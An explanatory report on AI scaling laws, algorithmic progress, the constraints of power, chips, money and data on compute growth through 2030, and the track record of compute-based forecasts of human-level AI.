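Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train hundreds of them that differ only in size and the amount of training text. They measure each model's performance by its *loss*, the average of −ln p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69.

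Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls smoothly as a power of the training compute C:

L is proportional to C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A formula fitted to a trend like this is called a *scaling law*. The trend held over about eight orders of magnitude, and the network's shape, such as its number of layers, had little effect on the loss. The paper advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

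Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they varied the size of the model at each of nine fixed levels of compute. Very small models had too few parameters to learn well, very large ones were trained on too little text, and the best size was in between. As compute grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

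To test the result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion instead of 280 billion, and learned from more than four times as much text. These changes raised the share of questions answered correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from 60.0 percent for Gopher to 67.6 percent for Chinchilla.

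The two papers reached different results mainly for technical reasons. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* relied on small models, left some parameters out of its count and did not adapt the training schedule to the amount of text. Later tests, including those in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), support equal scaling. Developers still deliberately depart from the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 learned from almost 39 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models for longer than the optimum because small models are cheaper to run.

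### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

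The original values of the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 models from the position and colour of each point on a graph in the original paper. Their fit to this data gave clearly different values.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
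| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so the errors looked tiny and the program stopped too early. The program also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Correcting the constants lowers the implied optimum from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which agrees with the team's other experiments and with how they trained Chinchilla.

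### What ten times more compute buys

Suppose a developer has 10^25 FLOP and uses 20 tokens per parameter. The rule C = 6ND then becomes C = 120N², so

N = √(10^25 / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 parameters, and D = 20N ≈ 5.8 × 10^12 tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own table lists nearly the same values, 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, for 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The corrected formula predicts the loss for this model and for one trained with ten times as much compute.

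| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.9 × 10^11 | 9.1 × 10^11 |
| Tokens | 5.8 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.0498 | 0.0334 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.0448 | 0.0294 |
| Total loss | 1.9118 | 1.8800 |

The loss falls by only 1.7 percent, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token, e^(−L), rises from 14.8 to 15.3 percent. Another factor of ten would reduce the loss by 0.021, compared with 0.032 for this one.

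The small drop in loss can understate the improvement, because most of the loss is unavoidable and the avoidable part falls by a third. The improvement also accumulates over a long text. The larger model would give a typical 1,000-token passage a probability e^32 (tens of trillions) times as high as the smaller model would.

The prediction is also an extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about as large as the gain from ten times more compute, so the formula predicts changes in loss more reliably than the loss itself. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that usually predicts the loss of larger models more accurately than Chinchilla's does.

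### Why loss does not predict abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and the loss on most tokens is a poor measure of difficult abilities. A model can lower its average loss by predicting common phrases better, without improving on the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

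Many tests also count an answer only if every part of it is right. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability p, so its expected score is p^10. If p rises steadily from 70 to 90 percent, the score rises from about 3 to 35 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy on each digit improved smoothly.

In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score on the MMLU exam would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded that in March 2022, more than a year early. A scaling law could have predicted Chinchilla's loss quite well, but not its exam results.

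### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress* means reaching the same result with fewer operations. If a new method needs a third of the compute, it has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The term usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

The standard estimate of how much algorithms have improved comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of hundreds of models by Anson Ho and colleagues. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Training became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period, while the compute used grew roughly 10 million-fold. The study therefore concludes that algorithms contributed less than compute. On a logarithmic scale, they supplied a little under 40 percent of the combined growth.

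Other estimates use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies what it costs to run models on standard tests. It looks at models that anyone can download, so that changes in companies' profit margins don't distort the prices, and then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a range of test scores and tracks the least training compute used to reach each one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and adds its author's own guess.

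| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | first stage of training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | cost of running open models | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI's author | all training | about 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | all training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The high estimates include post-training, which has improved rapidly since 2024. They also measure how quickly developers can catch up with an ability that already exists. Catching up is easier than reaching the ability first, because the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. Other developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

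The estimates also depend on the method of averaging. MIRI's 60 depends on how its author weighted the test scores, while the median is 16. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores, so a handful of data points can determine each trend. Epoch AI found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and considers only "several times per year" well supported. Ho's study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the study's estimate as much as nine times too high, or could make it too low.

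### Methods that need large machines

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against treating algorithmic progress as a stream of new ideas that help every developer equally, which is what a growth rate for algorithms suggests. They removed recent improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word order, from small models one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because their effects partly overlapped.

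They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, which dominated language modelling until about 2017, reads a text one token at a time. The Transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, can process many tokens at once during training. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a moderate loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

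If this trend continues, the known improvements together would make training 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer would account for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's balance between parameters and training text for another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with little compute would have gained far less from either.

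The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. Epoch AI also thinks better data explain much of the remaining progress, since companies now spend billions of dollars on data. But the result matches the chess experiments, in which new programs gained more from fast computers than old ones did. It also supports Sutton's view that the best methods are those that can use more computation.

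### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Until 2024, developers used most of their training compute to teach models to predict text. They could also use it for reinforcement learning, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear example. It took a model that had finished the first stage of training and rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model may have seen some of the answers in its training text, but it would have seen them before the reinforcement learning began, so this can't easily explain the increase.

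Models trained in this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises *inference compute*, the operations used each time a model runs. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74 percent of the same contest's problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, it reached 83 percent. With 1,000 attempts and a program to choose the best, it reached 93 percent. As in chess, each gain of similar size required multiplying the computation.

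More reasoning doesn't always help. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from reasoning longer before each move.

At first, developers could expand reinforcement learning with little additional compute. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as the first stage of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated that the two stages were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Rapid gains from reinforcement learning could therefore slow unless total compute grows faster or the methods become more efficient.

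Inference compute also complicates comparisons between models, because a higher score may partly reflect more spending on running the model. According to *The Price of Progress*, much of the progress on difficult tests has required models that cost more to run. However, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so an ability that is expensive at first usually becomes affordable soon afterwards.

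### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests become useless for measuring progress once models score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability c and each test a difficulty d and a steepness s, chosen so that the model's score is as close as possible to

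1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. It makes no assumption about training compute, so comparing its capability estimates with compute isn't circular.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach. Epoch AI reports that the index's highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra first, with 166 points in September 2026.

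Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate applies to both groups, models without reasoning gained about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the leading models since 2024 have gained about 20. In that case, compute can hardly explain the difference, and reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning are more likely causes. The calculation is rough, partly because outsiders don't know the training compute of the newest models.

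A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, and a single score does not show differences between skills. For example, Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest known case of a better model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 scored 85.7 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged 10 dollars per million tokens of output for GPT-5 and 150 dollars for GPT-4.5.

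Ordinary progress in methods could explain part of the result. If methods become 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, they become 1.7 to 3.2 times more efficient in six months, so GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4.5 with a third to three-fifths of the compute. GPT-5's clear lead suggests that the shift towards post-training also helped. GPT-5 also used more inference compute, because it could reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 could not.

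The case shows that training compute doesn't reliably predict which of two models is more capable when developers trained them differently, but not that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI's analysts expected the decrease in training compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would soon need as much compute as the first stage of training and further progress would again require larger training runs.

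### The case against scaling

Sceptics make two arguments. The first is that the returns to scale are falling. The scaling laws support this in a narrow sense, since each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the previous one. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging the first stage of training had levelled off. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this three months later, because it was very expensive and only modestly better than earlier models on many tests.

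Results since then contradict the prediction that AI progress as a whole would stall. The ECI has risen faster since 2024 than before, and the best models now solve nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. But these results don't refute Sutskever's narrower point, because much of the improvement came after the first stage of training. In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason.

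The other argument is that language models are the wrong design. Yann LeCun has long argued that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world works. He also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

That formula assumes that a model never detects its own mistakes, but reasoning models often do. Claude Mythos Preview completed about half of the tasks that take skilled people 16 hours, even though those tasks require a great many tokens. LeCun's objection about the physical world has held up better. Robots still struggle in ordinary homes, although general models are quickly getting better at controlling simulated robots.

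Sutton doubts that language models are an example of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake them. Through reinforcement learning, language models have since begun to learn more from their own experience, but they still do most of this learning before release. Higher test scores can't settle Sutton's objection, because almost none of the tests measure what a model learns over months of work.

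## Can the growth in computing power continue?

Computing power will probably keep growing quickly until about 2028, because companies are already building and financing the data centres for it. After that, growth depends mainly on whether AI earns enough to justify spending well over a trillion dollars a year. Electricity is the tightest physical limit on a single site. Developers have also gained computing power by lengthening training runs and by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but both sources will run out within a few years.

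### The leading machine in 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for the leading AI supercomputers to June 2030.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2028 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
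| Power | 300 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |

The 2030 machine would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Its buildings would add roughly $90 billion to the cost.

Growth is ahead of this projection so far. Colossus 2 reached about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in November 2026, about six months ahead of the trend line, although its owner divides it among several users. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI. With cooling and other overheads, it would need around 3 GW, more than the projection for that year. Reaching 9 GW by mid-2030 would then require tripling the record in two years, and no site on Epoch AI's list comes close to 9 GW.

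The planned sites also imply slower growth in electrical power than in the recent past. The record would rise from between 1,037 and 1,246 MW today to 2,263 MW in mid-2028, which is growth of 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, compared with 2.3 times a year since 2024. But the list includes only sites where construction has started. Epoch AI notes that builders can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, so a larger site could still open in 2028.

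### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest single training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
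| Chips available for the run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. In its projections, power would run short first and chips second.

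The machine that Pilz and colleagues project could carry out such a run, performing about 1.9 × 10^29 operations in nine months at 40 percent of its peak speed. Both projections extend similar trends, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Training runs have kept pace since the study appeared. The largest in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI used about ten times as much for Grok 4 a year later. From there, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

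### Electricity

The 2024 study based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The analysts expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. In a later white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

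The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so 9 GW is a small part of the national supply. But it is almost twice the peak capacity of the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub in 2024. Delivering that much power to one place is slow. New American power plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a developer can save time by generating electricity on site. The cost is manageable, since the study expected power to add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips in 2030.

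Companies have secured electricity faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate was that the best-supplied developer could get 8 GW for a training run in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI now forecasts total capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That capacity would be at many sites and would also serve users, but the forecast suggests that power will limit the size of a single site, probably between 2028 and 2030, before it limits a company's total capacity.

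Developers can get around the limit on one site by training a model across several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of training text, and the sites then combine their proposed changes to the model's parameters. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. Distance is a minor problem. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joined the sites, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds, which would still allow up to 240 million exchanges in 300 days.

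The amount of data exchanged is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single 2024 network switch would need about five seconds per exchange, which would limit the training run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding switches and fibre would raise the limit at least tenfold and cost little compared with the chips.

### Chips and memory

In 2024 the main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since the 2 million H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of the capacity that TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, had for chips of that generation.

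Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take the equivalent of almost 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 to allow such a run. It was about 20 million at the end of 2025, after tripling in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027.

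Shortages have instead raised prices and delayed projects. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Meta raised its spending forecast partly because components cost more (International Business Times, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, 2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, although its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Chip and memory production therefore already limits year-to-year growth, but it probably doesn't rule out the 2030 projection.

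### Money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets. They spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

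These sums are large even for such companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, roughly 40 percent of its annual revenue. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that the five spent $556.9 billion from January to September, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. They remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years of its use, but they now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

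Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of that amount. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support carries 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power.

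The case is good evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2030. Broadcom and Google, which guarantees some of the data-centre rents, profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI could weaken the borrower and the guarantors at the same time. The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Shareholders are also becoming less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in one day in October 2026, after it reported weak search growth and $51.4 billion of quarterly capital spending.

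### Training data

The web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, according to the 2024 study, roughly thirty times as much as the largest known training set. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take

6 × (2.5 × 10^13) × (5 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Developers would reach this point around 2029 if training compute grew fourfold a year. Images and video might triple the supply of training data, which would allow about nine times as much compute because the model would grow along with the data. It is unclear how much images and video would improve a model's reasoning.

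Models can also generate their own training data, most easily in mathematics and programming. The study estimated that this might roughly double the compute needed for a model. DeepMind went much further with AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as much compute on practice games as on training the network. But too much generated text can degrade a model. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, adds that training on reasoning problems may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has.

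Data is the least certain of the constraints. Estimates of the largest training run it would allow in 2030 vary by a factor of more than 3,000.

### Delays between chips

Adding chips can't speed up a training run indefinitely, because some steps must happen one after another. A neural network processes its layers in order, and it must finish one batch of text before it starts the next. The 2024 study estimated that each layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch within a group of eight chips. A model with 1,000 layers would therefore need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, however many chips its developer had. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the model could process up to about 1.3 × 10^16 tokens in nine months, about 800 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

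Signals take longer to travel between more distant chips, which lowers the limit on the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data would begin to hold back runs larger than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that delays would stop growth at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs could reach the first threshold in late 2027, but the second only after 2030. Larger batches would help, although increasing them beyond a certain size does little to improve training.

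### The limit on training time

The time spent training the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but very long runs are wasteful because better chips and methods arrive before they finish.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If a run lasts L years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, its value is proportional to

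L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If the current trend continues, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, if everything else stayed the same. Faster progress in methods would bring the limit forward. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months. But developers can add new chips during a run, which weakens the argument for stopping early. They can also make up for the lost growth by building larger clusters or training at more sites, though this costs more.

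### The developers' share of the world's chips

Leading developers have also gained computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025.

If their combined share starts at 20 percent and these rates continue, it will be

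20% × (4/3)^t

after t years. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world after less than three and a half years. They will have to slow down before then, since Google, Meta and many smaller companies need chips too.

Once the developers' share of the world's computing power stops rising, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 percent of the world's economic output. If spending levelled off, growth would be much slower but would continue, because companies would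 still add better chips each year.

### The case for a slowdown and the case against

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, partly because it will need much more computing power than it did recently. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated that developers had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Now that reinforcement learning is a large part of the total, another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by hundreds of thousands, which nobody can afford. He also judged from OpenAI's published results for o1 that multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning improved scores only about half as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor.

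If Ord is right, each gain will become more expensive just as developers reach the limits on training time and on their share of chips. But his argument assumes that methods stay roughly the same, and more efficient reinforcement learning would weaken it. His forecast is about 2027 and later, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

The case for continued growth depends on revenue. Better chips and training across several sites can overcome most of the technical limits for a few more years, but companies need income to pay for them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do a modest part of their work would justify trillions in investment.

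*Slowdown After 2028* argues that without such a commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for the first stage of training would take until around 2050. A slowdown around 2028 or 2029 therefore seems more likely than not, unless AI revenue keeps growing several-fold a year from a much larger base.

### The limit on chip efficiency

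Better chips can't offset rising power needs forever. Current AI chips use CMOS technology, in which transistors switch by moving electric charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient these chips can become. They added up the least energy a chip could use to switch its transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Part of the calculation uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy any device needs to erase one bit of information.

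"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of conventional chips, about 200 times that of chips at the time. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, chips would reach this limit around 2039, though progress would probably slow before then. After that, more computing power would require proportionally more electricity or a different kind of chip.

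### Decisions to pause

Developers or governments could also halt growth that is technically possible and affordable. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it strengthened its safety measures. A short pause leaves the chips in place, so training can resume at full scale. A government limit on new data centres or chip sales would slow the growth of computing power itself.

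## What have forecasts based on computing power said, and how have they fared?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it would need and when computers would have that much. Some of their hardware predictions came true almost to the year, but human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. The most detailed forecast of this kind, from 2020, also counted the computation needed for training and gave a median date of about 2050. It predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 very well but badly underestimated how fast methods would improve. Many forecasters now extrapolate from trends in what AI systems can already do, and use computing power mainly to judge whether those trends will speed up or slow down.

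### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, began making such estimates in the early 1970s, when he found a mainframe far too slow for even simple three-dimensional vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, while Moravec thought it needed faster hardware. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed.

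| Date of estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, in a project on the scale of Apollo | in about 10 years |
| late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | in about 20 years |
| mid-1980s | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| late 1990s | 10^14 | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

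Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, derives the last estimate from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of volume and got a tenth of that. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

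Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. ASCI Red reached 10^12 operations per second in 1997, about 20 years after he had said a supercomputer could do so. The personal computer he forecast came early. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that performs about 10^14 operations per second with 32-bit numbers. It cost $2,000, roughly what $1,000 was worth in 1998. The card doesn't match his forecast exactly, because it is only part of a computer and he counted general-purpose instructions. It also has just 32 gigabytes of memory, while the connections in a brain might store around 100 terabytes.

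His predictions about intelligence were much less accurate. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that engineers could close a million-fold gap between computers and brains in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". Thirty years later, Roadrunner was ten times as fast as even his highest estimate for the brain, but software still recognised everyday objects poorly.

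Moravec's defence is that AI researchers couldn't use such machines. Their own computers stayed at around a million instructions per second until about 1990. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claims that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster hardware. Image recognition improved suddenly once networks ran on graphics chips, which supports his claim. But this doesn't show that AI becomes as capable as a person once its hardware is as fast as a brain.

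### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this type in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020, and predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029. He thought a hundred times as much computing power was needed as Moravec did, but expected it ten years sooner because he believed that the rate of growth was itself increasing.

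Kurzweil's hardware prediction failed. In 2020 a $700 graphics card performed about 3 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he had predicted. Lower precision narrows the gap but doesn't close it. His prediction about conversation looks much better. Current chatbots can pass for people in short text chats, though the bet he made on the date he predicted requires hours of questioning by judges.

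His record is the reverse of Moravec's, because the hardware he predicted came late but the capability may arrive on time. If ability depended on matching the brain's speed, both predictions should have failed.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom also used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. That period ends in seven years.

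### Cotra's anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to train one, which is far greater for a neural network. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. A model counts as transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

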